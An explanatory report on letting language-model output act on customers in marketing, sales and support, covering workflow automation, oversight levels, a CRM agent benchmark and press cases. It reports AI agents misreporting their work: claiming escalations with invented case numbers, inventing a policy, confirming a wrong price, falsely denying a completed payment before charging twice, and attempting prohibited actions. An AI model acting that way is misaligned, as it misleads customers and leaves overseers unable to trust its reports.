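# Acting on language-model output in marketing, sales and support without human review

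## How a model's output becomes an action on a customer

Companies use language models, programs that take in text and produce text in reply, in marketing, sales and support to sort customers into groups, judge the tone of messages and decide requests. The output has no effect until an employee or software carries it into the company's other systems. An employee can read the model's suggestion and then send the email or pay the refund. Alternatively, the model can produce a label, and software can apply a rule to that label and send an email before any employee has seen either.

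An action is anything such a workflow does that changes a record or reaches a customer: an email, a discount, a refund, or a new label in the customer relationship management (CRM) database. The CRM holds the customer records, and the company runs its campaigns from it. Leaving the employee out saves time and wages, and it lets a company write individually to more customers than any staff could handle. It also means that nobody checks a mistaken label before it affects the customer. Whether leaving the employee out is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong and whether a reviewer would have noticed.

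A hypothetical company sells a monthly subscription to 100,000 customers. It wants a language model to answer support requests, issue refunds, send marketing campaigns and find customers who are likely to cancel. These jobs differ in reach, meaning the number of customers or records that one action affects. A refund affects one account, while a campaign can affect all 100,000.

### From a message to a discount

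One of those customers writes in the contact form that the company charged her card twice in March and that she is thinking of leaving. The marketing team wants messages like this to trigger a discount offer.

In *LLM actions* (LLM stands for large language model), Customer.io describes a feature of its automated customer messaging software that can do this. A marketer builds the workflow by dragging blocks into a diagram, without writing code. The workflow then runs as follows.

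1. The form submission starts the automation for this customer.
2. The software assembles the prompt, which is the written instruction to the model. The marketer wrote it once, with placeholders, and for each customer the software replaces these with the text of the message and with data from the customer's record, such as her plan.
3. The model returns a value in a fixed format. The marketer has chosen the type of value beforehand: a number, a date, true or false, or a "single select", which is one entry from a list. Here the list is "wants to cancel", "billing problem" and "other".
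4. The software stores the value as an attribute, a named entry attached to the customer.
5. A condition further down the diagram reads the attribute. This is the trigger, the rule that starts an action when the model's output takes a given value. "Wants to cancel" leads to the branch with the discount.
6. The email goes out.

The later steps depend on the fixed format in step 3, because a simple rule can compare a word with a list but cannot act on a paragraph of prose. The format guarantees only that the answer is on the list. This customer has two problems, but the field holds one value. If the model picks "wants to cancel", every part of the software works as designed, but she receives a discount on a subscription that the company has already overcharged her for, and nobody looks into the second charge.

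How long a wrong label lasts depends on step 4. By default, Customer.io keeps the label only while the customer is in that automation, so an error affects her only there. The marketer can instead save the label to the customer's permanent profile, where other campaigns can use it too. A wrong label on the profile can keep placing her in the wrong segment (a group of customers the company selects for the same treatment) until something overwrites it.

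Failed calls can leave old labels in place as well. When the model step fails, Customer.io retries it twice and then moves the customer on without the new value. It stores a fallback value if the marketer has set one; otherwise, any earlier value remains. If the model labelled a customer "likely to cancel" in March and the June run fails with no fallback set, the trigger still uses the March label, and a customer who has since become satisfied gets a discount to stay.

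The model a workflow uses can change after the workflow is finished. When a provider retires a model, Customer.io automatically moves the workflow to the available model closest in function and cost. Google was to retire its Gemini 2.5 models on October 20, 2026, and Customer.io moved workflows that used the cheapest of them to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The safety settings that a company had configured for Gemini then stopped applying. Customer.io advises customers to review the output after such a move, but the workflow keeps sending emails even if no one does.

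These steps have also become easier to build. In July 2026, when Customer.io's *LLM actions* were still labeled beta, marketers wrote the prompt themselves or adapted a template. By December 1, marketers on some accounts could describe what they wanted in a sentence, and Customer.io would write the prompt, create the output fields and run the step on one sample customer. Each account gets 20 free tests a day, and further tests cost the same as live runs. Twenty tests will catch little besides gross mistakes. A step with a true error rate of 14 percent would still pass all 20 about one time in twenty, and it would mislabel about 14,000 of 100,000 customers.

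Customer.io warns marketers that model-written emails contain "content that hasn't been reviewed by your team", that models sometimes miscategorize data, and that such messages should not cover sensitive matters. It suggests having its AI assistant draft a template instead, which a person can check once before thousands of customers receive it. That check covers the wording but not the labels a model assigns to customers, so an approved message can still go to the wrong people.

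### Fixed workflows and agents

The discount workflow contains one model step, and the marketer has decided everything else in advance. The model cannot issue a refund because no branch of the workflow leads to one. An agent, by contrast, is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out actions, and it chooses which ones to use. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes agents by a loop in which they gather context, take an action, observe the outcome and repeat.

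An agent with access to the payment system might have served the double-charged customer better. It could look up her payments, find and refund the second charge, confirm that the refund went through and write to her, but it could also refund the wrong charge. The company can see every action that could reach a customer in the fixed workflow's diagram. If it uses an agent instead, it can list the tools and set limits on them, but it cannot list in advance the order or circumstances in which the agent will use them.

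The fixed workflow doesn't need less watching just because it can do less. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes agency, the range of things a system can do, from autonomy, the extent to which it operates without a person, and notes that the two vary independently. The discount workflow can do only one thing, but it can do it to every customer without anyone checking. A refund agent with ten tools has much more agency, but much less autonomy if it asks for approval before each payment.

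Most systems in use seem to be nearer the fixed end. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and surveyed practitioners about 86 deployed systems, between April and November 2025. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. In the survey, 68 percent of systems ran at most about ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47 percent ran fewer than five. Teams said in interviews that they accepted less capability in return for control. Outside customers were the main users of 40 percent of the surveyed systems. Systems that faced these customers had especially tight restrictions, including fixed sequences and mandatory approval at critical steps.

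These numbers probably make the field look better than it is. The researchers recruited participants largely through their professional networks, the teams were engineers who build agents professionally, and Pan and colleagues do not treat the results as fixed estimates of prevalence. Such a sample is unlikely to include a marketer who drags a model block into a campaign. Some of the interviewed teams kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade could break a working agent. That risk is relevant to marketers too, but Customer.io replaces models automatically, so its users can't choose to keep the old one.

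### Where the person stands

A company can choose among three levels of human oversight for an action. With a human in the loop, the action waits until someone approves or rejects it. With a human on the loop, the action starts automatically, and a person watches and can intervene. At the third level, nobody looks at individual actions. The subscription company could use any of the three in each department.

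| | Marketing | Sales | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human in the loop** | A model picks a segment and drafts a campaign; a manager approves both before the first email leaves | A model proposes 20 percent off a business customer's renewal; a salesperson accepts or rejects the offer | A model proposes a $40 refund; an employee approves the payment |
| **Human on the loop** | A campaign goes out in batches through the morning; a marketer watches the complaints and can stop it | A model sends follow-up emails to prospects; a salesperson watches the replies and can halt the sequence | A model answers customers in live chat; an employee follows several conversations and can take one over |
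| **No human** | The label "likely to cancel" sends a discount email at once | A model scores new enquiries and sends the weak ones a standard refusal | A model grants refunds below a set amount and closes the request |

*Recursive Governance* (2026), a paper on scoring the risk of agents, uses a finer scale of five levels. At the first level, every action needs explicit approval. At the second, an action goes ahead after a waiting period unless someone intervenes. At the third, a person reads summary logs once a day. At the fourth, only exceptions go to a person, and at the fifth, nobody reviews individual actions.

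For customer work, the important division comes after the second level. A marketer who reads yesterday's log can correct a label in the database and learn that the prompt needs fixing, but she cannot take back yesterday's emails, so her review did not protect the customers who received them. Human-on-the-loop oversight therefore works only where an action takes long enough to interrupt. A reviewer can interrupt a campaign that goes out in batches over three hours, but can stop a single email only if the company builds in a delay.

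Waiting for approval does little harm in many jobs. Two thirds of the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed could tolerate response times of minutes or longer, and some of the teams they interviewed processed requests hourly or overnight. Campaigns and most refunds can wait a few hours, but a customer in a live chat will not. The approver's attention is a harder problem, because someone who approves hundreds of harmless requests in a row may stop reading them (approval fatigue).

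### How common unreviewed action is

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is one of the few studies that measure agents' actions one by one. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool by an agent, such as running a piece of code or sending a message. Claude classified each call from its context. About 80 percent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. In 73 percent, a human appeared to be involved in some way, though not necessarily by approving each action. Only 0.8 percent, or roughly 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible.

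The figures are much weaker evidence for customer work than for agent use as a whole, where a quick reading suggests that people supervise most of what agents do and that little of it is permanent.

The 73 percent is an upper bound. When the researchers checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it had found no human involved, but it sometimes found one who was not there. A typical cause was text from a person who was not steering the agent, such as a user's message that the agent was moderating or analysing. Every support request contains such text, so this error may well be larger in support than elsewhere. Claude could also miss human involvement, because a company's employees may review the output later, outside Anthropic's view. The sample does not show which error is larger.

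The sample also leans heavily towards programming. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and customer service no more than a few percent. The software vendor Cosmic puts marketing and copywriting at 4.4 percent and sales and customer databases at 4.3 percent. Sampling by call overstates programming's share, because a coding agent may edit files hundreds of times in one job. All the traffic came from one provider, between late 2025 and early 2026.

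The 0.8 percent share of irreversible actions is an average over a million mostly technical calls, and a company that connects a model to its campaigns should expect a share many times higher. A programmer can usually restore an edited file, but every successful run of the discount workflow ends with an email to a customer, which is Anthropic's own example of an irreversible action. The discount workflow might not even appear in such a sample, because the model only returns a label and Customer.io's software sends the email.

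The study does include some evidence on customer work, which suggests that agents handle it fairly independently. The researchers had Claude score autonomy from 1 to 10, and triage of customer service requests scored above 6, at the high end, as did agents that enter data science competitions. The scores are rough and useful only for comparison.

In separate data from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, new users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of the agent's turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They had moved from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (on the loop). Anthropic concludes that rules should not require approval of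 every action and should focus on whether a person can intervene when it counts. Anthropic sells these agents, which is a reason for some caution. Software, as Anthropic concedes, is also unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release, and companies have no such test for an apology to an angry subscriber.

Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 provides a measure that more closely reflects workflows with a single model step. It found that 77 percent of business use through the programming interface followed patterns of automation, compared with about half of use in Anthropic's chat product. Automated use still dominated business traffic in January 2026. These figures show that companies mostly hand whole tasks to the model, but they do not measure whether an employee reads the result afterwards.

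The newest adoption figures come from the consultancy McKinsey, which surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 percent of respondents at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organizations, which almost certainly include the subscription company, the share stayed at 22 percent. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, which breaks down the survey's results by function, reports that 9 percent of all respondents were scaling agents in service operations and 8 percent in marketing and sales. In consumer goods and retail, agents were most common in marketing and sales.

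McKinsey's survey counted a system as an agent only if it could plan and carry out several steps on its own. The discount workflow does no planning, so the 8 and 9 percent figures don't include it or any other campaign with a single model block in the middle. Such campaigns may well be more common than agents, since they are so easy to build.

Spending suggests that companies will act on model output more often. Daftari (2026), in *AI agents are reshaping the business of marketing*, describes companies using agents to plan campaigns, analyse performance and produce content. destinationCRM's *Service and Support Leaders Expand Human Agent Responsibilities* reports surveys by the research firm Gartner in which marketing chiefs put an average of 15.3 percent of their budgets into AI, while only 30 percent said their ability to use it was mature. In customer service, 63 percent of leaders were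 gradually shrinking their frontline staff, the employees a company would ask to approve a model's refunds, by not replacing people who left, and 85 percent were adding tasks to the jobs of those who stayed.

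## How often agents take the wrong action, and cases that reached customers

To find out how often an agent is wrong, a tester has to compare what it told the customer with what it did to the records. Suppose the customer whom the subscription company charged twice in March asks for a refund, and an agent replies that it has refunded the second charge. The reply would be the same whether the agent refunded that charge, refunded the wrong one, or never called the payment system.

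### Testing actions as well as answers

Earlier tests of customer work mostly graded answers. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) gave 4,280 requests to agents connected to the databases of two invented companies. Tasks included deciding which queue a support case belonged in and whether a sales quote broke a rule. The leading agents succeeded on about 58 percent of tasks when the request included all the details, and on about 35 percent when they had to get the details from a simulated user over several messages. They also rarely refused requests for confidential information, such as another customer's phone number, and instructing them to refuse often made them worse at their ordinary tasks.

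Those scores are now out of date, since they come from models of the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro generation. The agents also had read-only access to the database, so they could give wrong answers but couldn't issue refunds by mistake.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) gives agents tools that do change records. Like the earlier test, it comes from Salesforce, which sells customer databases. Its 555 tasks cover nine areas of business, including customer support, retail, payments, sales and marketing, and each starts with a fresh set of invented records. A second language model, GPT-5 mini, plays the customer. It is given the customer's goal and, like a real customer, sees only the agent's replies, which it responds to for up to 30 turns. When the conversation ends, software checks the log of the agent's tool calls and the final state of the records.

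The software looks for different things in each task, because every task has its own list of checks. There are six kinds:

- The agent successfully carried out the required actions, such as processing a return.
- It used the right arguments, meaning the values that go with an action, such as the account and the amount.
- It acted in the right order, for example by validating a transfer before making it.
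- Its reply contained what the customer needed to know.
- The records ended up in the right state.
- It broke no prohibition. If a customer only wants to know her balance, for instance, the agent must not process a payment.

The agent succeeds only if it passes every check on the list. If each check *c* has the value 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the score for the task is the product

*Y* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ

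so a single failure brings it to zero, and a pleasant reply cannot make up for a missing refund. GPT-5 mini grades the reply without seeing the tool calls or the records. Ordinary software decides everything else, and the model cannot overrule it. An attempt at a forbidden action counts as a failure even when the tool refuses to carry it out.

One of the payment tasks shows why the records have to be checked separately. The simulated customer wants to pay $15.50 by PayPal. The agent has to take the payment, send a receipt, award loyalty points, log the transaction, and then tell the customer that she has earned 155 points. In one trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all of this in its first turn. The customer then pressed it for timestamps and reference numbers that the tools had never returned. The agent falsely replied that it had made up its earlier result, and on a later turn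 it ran the whole checkout again.

| Check | What the task required | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Payment, receipt, loyalty points, log entry | All four, twice | Pass |
| Arguments | Correct values for these actions | Correct | Pass |
| Order | Payment, then receipt, points and log entry | As required | Pass |
| Reply | The customer learns that she earned 155 points | She did | Pass |
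| Records | A loyalty balance of 155 | 310 | Fail |

The check on actions confirms that the required calls are in the log, but it doesn't flag a second set of the same calls. The model that graded the reply found the sentence about 155 points and reported no contradiction, although the agent had denied a payment it had taken. Only a check written specifically for the loyalty balance caught the error. In a real shop, the customer would have been charged twice and paid $31.00 in total.

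### What sixteen systems scored

Banerjee and colleagues ran sixteen systems through all 555 tasks. In the first run, the share of tasks on which a system passed every check (strict success) ranged from 64.32 to 83.60 percent. Even the best system failed about one task in six. The top eight scored within three percentage points of each other, so the overall score is little help in choosing among them. Price is little help either, since Claude Opus 5 cost nearly twelve times as much to run as Gemini 3.8 Flash and scored slightly lower.

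The table gives six of the sixteen, in percent.

| System | All tasks, first run | Customer support, first run | All tasks, mean of three runs | Tasks passed in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.60 | 63.2 | 85.53 | 78.20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.70 | 65.6 | 83.29 | 73.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.26 | 61.6 | 81.67 | 73.65 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 78.74 | 68.0 | 78.62 | 67.93 |
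| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.04 | 56.0 | 77.00 | 68.65 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 64.32 | 32.0 | 63.12 | 52.43 |

Customer support was the hardest area for every system. The average score was 56.35 percent, more than 20 points below travel, the next hardest. The best support result, 68 percent, came from Muse Glimmer 30B, which ranked twelfth overall. GPT-4.1 Nano, one of the cheapest models in the test, passed 81 percent of the retail tasks but 32 percent of the support tasks. A company that had tried it only on orders and returns would have overestimated how well it handles support. The scores don't show why support is so much harder, but they are a good reason to test an agent on the job it will do.

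All sixteen systems failed most often on the required actions, which accounted for 54 of the 91 tasks that Gemini 3.8 Flash failed. Extra calls don't fail this check, as the double checkout shows, so in most of these cases the agent probably left an action undone or couldn't complete it. Far fewer failures, between 4 and 15 per system, came mainly from breaking a prohibition. For the subscription company, this means the typical bad outcome is a refund that never arrives, while a refund to the wrong person is rarer.

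An action the agent failed to take does the most damage when its reply says the action was done, because then neither the customer nor the company has a reason to check. For four of the systems, the researchers calculated what the scores would have been if they had graded only the reply, and found that this overstated success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash would have been credited with 524 successes, 60 of which were failures. The gap needs careful interpretation because 153 of the 555 tasks have no check on the reply, so they pass automatically when only the reply is graded. Still, a manager who judges an agent by reading its conversations, without checking the payment records, is also grading only the replies.

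Prohibitions don't solve the problem either. On the 165 tasks whose checks included at least one thing the agent must not do, the sixteen systems broke no prohibition in 91.2 percent of trials but completed the whole task in only 66.8 percent. In nearly a quarter of trials, the agent obeyed the prohibitions but did not complete the task. Nemotron Super 3 120B had the highest share of trials without a violation, at 95.2 percent, but it ranked fourteenth overall and made the fewest tool calls. An agent that does very little will break very few rules, so a company that tests only for forbidden behaviour may choose an agent that seldom completes its tasks.

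Agents broke a prohibition in the remaining 8.8 percent of trials, which is a lot for a rule the company means to be absolute. This figure counts all attempts, including some that the tool refused and that would have done no harm in a live system. How often attempts succeed depends on the company's own software.

### Why one successful test is not enough

An agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time, so Banerjee and colleagues ran the whole benchmark three times. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.53 percent but passed only 78.20 percent of the tasks in all three runs. It passed 480 tasks in both the second and third runs, but 30 tasks had a different result in the third run than in the second.

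If every run of every task independently had an 85.53 percent chance of success, the agent would pass all three runs on about 63 percent of tasks (0.8553³). The actual figure is much higher, so the failures must be concentrated on certain tasks. Many of them recur, and a company can find those before launch by testing a wide range of requests, but it can find the intermittent ones only by repeating the same request several times.

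Few people who build such workflows will test the same customer more than once without being told to. A marketer with Customer.io's 20 free tests a day is likely to spend them on 20 different customers. She will learn something about failures that recur, but almost nothing about failures that occur only some of the time. Testing five customers four times each would show her some of the latter, but would cover only five kinds of message.

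Total scores varied less between runs than results on individual tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first in all three runs, and the order of the sixteen systems stayed broadly the same, though some neighbouring systems swapped places. One run over several hundred tasks is probably enough for a company that only wants to compare systems, but it isn't enough for one that wants to know whether its refund request will go through.

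### How far to trust the benchmark

These percentages don't estimate how often a live agent gets things wrong, because the tasks deliberately include ambiguous requests, customers who try to manipulate the agent and requests the agent should refuse. A real support desk gets fewer of these and more routine questions, such as where a parcel is. The systems scored between about 72 and 88 percent on the tasks the researchers labelled easy, and between 50 and 80 percent on the hard ones.

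However, a model is an imperfect substitute for a real customer and sometimes behaves strangely. In one trial outside the main ranking, an agent running on Grok 4.6 had to report the status of an order. It asked for a PIN that it didn't need, and the simulated customer invented one. The agent tried the invented PIN 18 times and ran out of time, although it had already looked up the order and could have reported that the parcel had arrived. The agent handled the task badly, but the test was also at fault. Invented records are also tidier than a real customer database, where one customer may appear under two spellings and an outdated label may remain for months.

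The grading is probably too lenient in one respect, because strict success covers only the checks written for each task. Only 200 of the 555 tasks check the state of the records at all. A second checkout like the one above could count as a success unless the task checked the right record or prohibited the extra action.

The evidence for marketing and sales is thin. The benchmark has 21 marketing tasks and 18 sales tasks, compared with 125 in support. GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 18 sales tasks, but an agent that fails 15 percent of the time could also pass that many in a row. None of the marketing tasks contains a prohibition, so the scores don't show whether an agent would target customers it was supposed to leave alone. Marketers have the most reason to fear that mistake because a campaign can reach so many people.

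The researchers ran the models with low reasoning effort, which may have lowered some scores, and showed the agent only some of its tools on each turn. A company with a different set-up could get different results from the same model. Salesforce also has a commercial interest in how people judge agents that work in customer databases, and it built part of the benchmark from its own collection of example workflows. However, it has published the benchmark's code, and an average of 56 percent in customer support does little to promote such agents. The comparisons within the test seem the safest findings to apply elsewhere, namely that replies look better than records, support is harder than retail, and a single run makes the agent look more reliable than it is.

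### Five errors that reached customers

Press reports cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody counts the conversations that went well, but they show how errors get past a company and who finds them.

In April 2025, users of the coding tool Cursor noticed that they were logged out whenever they switched devices. Some of them emailed support, and "Sam" replied that this was expected behaviour under a new login policy. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Sam was a bot and the policy did not exist. The only action was sending an email, which any company might consider harmless enough to do without review. But nothing checked the email against the company's actual policies, and a search for the new policy would have found no match.

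The invented policy also did harm by explaining a bug that logged people out as intended behavior, which gave customers a reason to stop reporting it. Support requests are one of the main ways a company learns about bugs. A user posted about the replies on Hacker News and Reddit, other users reported cancelling their subscriptions, and a cofounder apologized on Reddit. Goldman writes of a wave of cancellations but gives no number, so the cost is hard to judge.

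Unlike Cursor's bot, which made up a policy, the agent at Who Gives A Crap, an Australian company that sells toilet paper by subscription, repeated the company's own mistake. In July 2026 the company told subscribers that prices would go up by a few dollars. One customer had been paying $66 for 48 rolls, but a typo in the email to this customer gave the new price as $69.50 for 24 rolls instead of 48. When the customer wrote back to ask, the agent confirmed the wrong figure and apologized for the unclear messaging, according to *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026).

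CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent* puts the supposed price increase at from $1.38 to $2.90 a roll, while the true new price was about $1.45. A price that more than doubled should have raised a doubt. The company says it found and corrected the root cause, but the published accounts don't describe it. If the agent took the company's own email as its source, the common safeguard of comparing a reply with the documents the agent used would have missed the error, because the two agreed. The reply needed to be checked against the subscription record or the price list.

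CXM recommends that an agent look up a price again when a customer disputes it, and pass the conversation to a person if it cannot. It also observes that companies usually test whether the first answer is right, but less often test what happens when the customer objects. The advice fits the double checkout in the benchmark, where the agent did everything correctly until the customer started asking questions. At Who Gives A Crap, the damage was small. The news site SmartCompany published the exchange, and the company shut the agent down, sent the customer a correction and began to reconsider AI's role in its support.

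At Meta, a support bot failed to take an action it said it was taking. Daniel Fisk Bennett, who makes outdoor videos, needed to change his Facebook page to his legal name to get paid. KIRO 7, a television station in Washington State, reported that the bot led him in circles for days, over dozens of messages. When he asked for a human, the bot said it was escalating his case, then reportedly gave him a case number. He asked whether it had misled him on purpose, and it answered "Yeah, kinda" and explained that it had generated a fake number to play along.

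That confession is very weak evidence of what the bot did or why, because Fisk Bennett's question suggested the answer, and language models often go along with what a user suggests. In the benchmark's checkout, the agent also said under questioning that it had made up its result, when it had not. The bot probably did invent the number, since Mitchell reports that it had no way to escalate a case, but he reports no confirmation from Meta.

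A company's software can block any reply that contains a case number the ticket system never issued. It can also hold back the words "I have escalated this" until the log shows a successful call to the escalation tool. The benchmark checks actions in the same way, but after the fact. Without such a check, the customer had to do the checking himself, and he found out only because he was suspicious, while other customers with invented case numbers would have kept waiting.

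In early 2026, Olive, the assistant used by Australia's largest supermarket chain, Woolworths, told shoppers about its mother and gave wrong prices for basic items. Press coverage tended to treat these as a single problem.

The remarks about the mother were scripted, not generated by a model. In a statement quoted by OverSixty, Woolworths said that Olive had been in use since 2018 and that an employee had written a number of replies about birthdays several years earlier to make it more personable. They appear to have run whenever a customer entered a birth date. The Robin Report's *Woolworths’ Chatbot Went Rogue* describes how Woolworths upgraded Olive at the start of 2026 with Google's Gemini Enterprise, which allowed it to put items in a customer's basket. The old replies remained after the upgrade. A person had written and presumably approved them for a simple chatbot, and nobody seems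 to have asked whether they still suited an assistant that people might take for something more. The remedy was to review the old scripts during the upgrade, not to make the model more accurate. Woolworths removed the replies after customers complained.

Woolworths' statement about birthdays doesn't account for how Olive handled prices. The University of Sydney's *Woolworths AI agent rambled about its mother* (2026) explains that a language model does not know today's prices unless a company connects it to a live database, and that a weak connection can produce old ones. The version in The Conversation adds that when its author asked for the price of a product, Olive checked whether it was in stock and explained the pickup fees. A wrong price matters more than an imaginary mother, particularly when the assistant can also fill the basket, but press coverage focused on the mother. Counting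 press reports to measure model errors will therefore include a script from the last decade and may well miss the prices.

The fifth case comes from sales and is the closest to the workflows that marketers build for themselves. In chiefmartec's *Close encounters with zombie martech automations and AI agents*, a marketing technology blogger describes downloading a report from a software vendor. Within a couple of minutes, he received a well-written personal email from a sales representative. He replied that he was not really a prospect, but nobody answered. A couple of hours later, he received a stock email from the same representative's address offering a demonstration. A week later, he received another that addressed him as an employee of the wrong company.

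He could not see inside the vendor's systems, but he guesses that an agent wrote the first email without the representative seeing it, received his reply, could not handle it and put him into an automated sequence. He thinks a separate data service then added the wrong company to his record. If he is right, several products each worked roughly as designed, and the error arose in the handoffs between them. Two rules would have prevented most of it. One would stop the sequence when the recipient replies, and the other would compare the company name with the one he entered on the form, if the form asked for it.

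The harm was trivial, perhaps one lost contact and some embarrassment. The case is worrying because the vendor would probably not learn of the mistake. The blogger didn't name the company, and most people who receive such an email delete it. The same could happen to thousands of recipients, and the vendor would see at most a slightly lower response rate.

The published accounts of the other four cases also begin with a customer or a journalist, not with the company's own monitoring. This is partly because errors that a company catches itself don't make the news. The press also favours errors in replies, because customers can post screenshots of them and they can cost the company money. Air Canada, for example, had to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's wrong advice about a refund. Errors in records are less likely to be reported, because few customers will complain to a newspaper about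 155 extra loyalty points, and customers can't see a wrong label in the company's database. Errors in records are therefore likely to be more common, relative to errors in replies, than the reported cases suggest.

### How many companies have withdrawn an agent

The broadest figure on failures in live use comes from Sinch, which sells companies the infrastructure for messages, calls and emails to their customers. In its survey, *Early findings from 2,500+ enterprise leaders*, 74 percent of companies had shut down or rolled back an agent in customer communications because of a "governance failure". A high failure rate helps Sinch sell its infrastructure. Its product chief told ITPro (*AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service*) that engineering teams spend much of their time on safety systems that their communications infrastructure should provide.

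The method is better than that of many vendor surveys. Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026) reports that an independent panel recruited 2,527 decision-makers in ten countries in January 2026. All of them worked on AI in customer communications at organizations that had at least 1,000 employees and either used such AI or planned to. The results therefore describe large companies committed to the technology, and they rely on managers' accounts of their own organizations.

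It is unclear what the 74 percent is a share of. The early findings present it as a share of all the companies, 62 percent of which had an agent in production, and give 75 percent for that group. If both figures are right, about 72 percent of the companies without an agent in production must once have had one and withdrawn it, which is possible but hard to believe. Elsewhere, Sinch (2026) gives the 74 percent as the average among organizations that had reached production, which makes more sense.

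The rollback rate also doesn't measure how often agents make mistakes. It counts a company that paused one chatbot for an afternoon the same as a company that abandoned three. ITPro reports that respondents' main reasons were exposure of customer data (31 percent), hallucinations or risk to the brand (22 percent) and a lack of auditability (16 percent), meaning that the company could not reconstruct what the agent had done. Only the second is mainly about wrong output, and an agent can expose a customer's data in an accurate reply. The rate was 63 percent in Sinch's North American results and 83 percent in the Asia-Pacific edition of Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026). Agents may fail more often in some regions, but respondents may also differ in what they call a rollback.

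In July, Sinch (2026) reported that 60 percent of top executives were very confident in their organization's AI programs, compared with 43 percent of the directors and managers who ran them.

In the survey, companies with "fully mature" controls had withdrawn agents more often, at 81 percent. IT Brew's *AI customer communications agents have a governance problem* points out that the companies rated their own controls. Sinch attributes the result to better monitoring, which catches failures that other companies miss. This is plausible, and it fits the cases above, in which customers often noticed the failure first. But two other explanations also fit the percentages. Companies with mature controls may run more agents, which gives them more chances to have withdrawn one, and some may have built their controls because an agent had already failed.

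## Errors in sorting customers into segments

Customers can't see when they have been mislabeled, so the company has to look for errors in its segments itself. It will most likely check the share of labels that are correct, but that share can be high even when most of a campaign's budget is spent on the wrong people.

### How 89.5 percent accuracy produces a bad campaign

Suppose the subscription company wants to send a €15 discount to everyone who will cancel in the next three months. Of its 100,000 customers, 5,000 will cancel. The model correctly flags 80 percent of those 5,000 and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 95,000.

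| | Will cancel | Will stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged, gets the discount** | 4,000 | 9,500 | 13,500 |
| **Not flagged** | 1,000 | 85,500 | 86,500 |
| **Total** | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

The model classifies 89,500 customers correctly, an accuracy of 89.5 percent. But 9,500 of the 13,500 discounts go to people who would have stayed anyway, at a cost of €142,500. The label's precision, the share of flagged customers who are really about to cancel, is only 29.6 percent.

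Precision is low because few customers cancel. If *b* is the share of all customers who will cancel (the base rate), *r* the share of those whom the model finds, and *f* the share of the others whom it wrongly flags, then

precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Because 19 customers stay for every one who leaves, a modest error rate among those who stay produces more wrong flags than correct ones, even when the model identifies leavers well. The same model's precision would be 67 percent if 20 percent of customers were about to cancel, and 7 percent if only 1 percent were. To reach 50 percent precision at the actual base rate, the company would have to reduce the share of staying customers it wrongly flags from 10 percent to about 4 percent.

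Accuracy hardly registers any of this. A rule that flags nobody would be 95 percent accurate here.

A poorly chosen test sample also hides the problem. If a marketer tries the prompt on 100 customers who cancelled last year and 100 who stayed, the model flags 80 of the first group and 10 of the second, so its precision appears to be 89 percent. It appears that high because half of the test customers are leavers, compared with one in twenty in the database. Customer.io's free daily tests cover only twenty customers, and a random sample of that size would include one future leaver on average.

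### How well language models label text

The error rates above are invented. The closest large body of evidence comes from social science, where researchers have models label tweets, news articles and political speeches.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 text-labelling tasks. They then used the labels to compare two groups of texts, for example to test whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. The conclusions differed from those based on human labels about 31 percent of the time with the best models and about half the time with the smallest. GPT-4o, the best of the 18, found a difference in 26 percent of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, it missed 32 percent and reversed the direction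 of another 4 percent.

A marketer makes the same kind of comparison when she asks whether customers on the cheap plan complain about the price more than others do. She could reach the wrong conclusion even if the model scored well on individual labels. On one task, some set-ups scored 93 percent on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of cases found, and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Random errors would mostly blur the difference between two groups. Some models did worse than random errors would, which suggests that their errors leaned in one direction.

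The 31 percent figure probably overstates the risk today, because the models date from 2024 and 2025 and the researchers counted a conclusion as wrong whenever it crossed the threshold for statistical significance. A few changed labels can push a borderline result across that threshold, and wrong conclusions were most frequent near it. But they were also common far from it, so borderline results explain only part of the figure.

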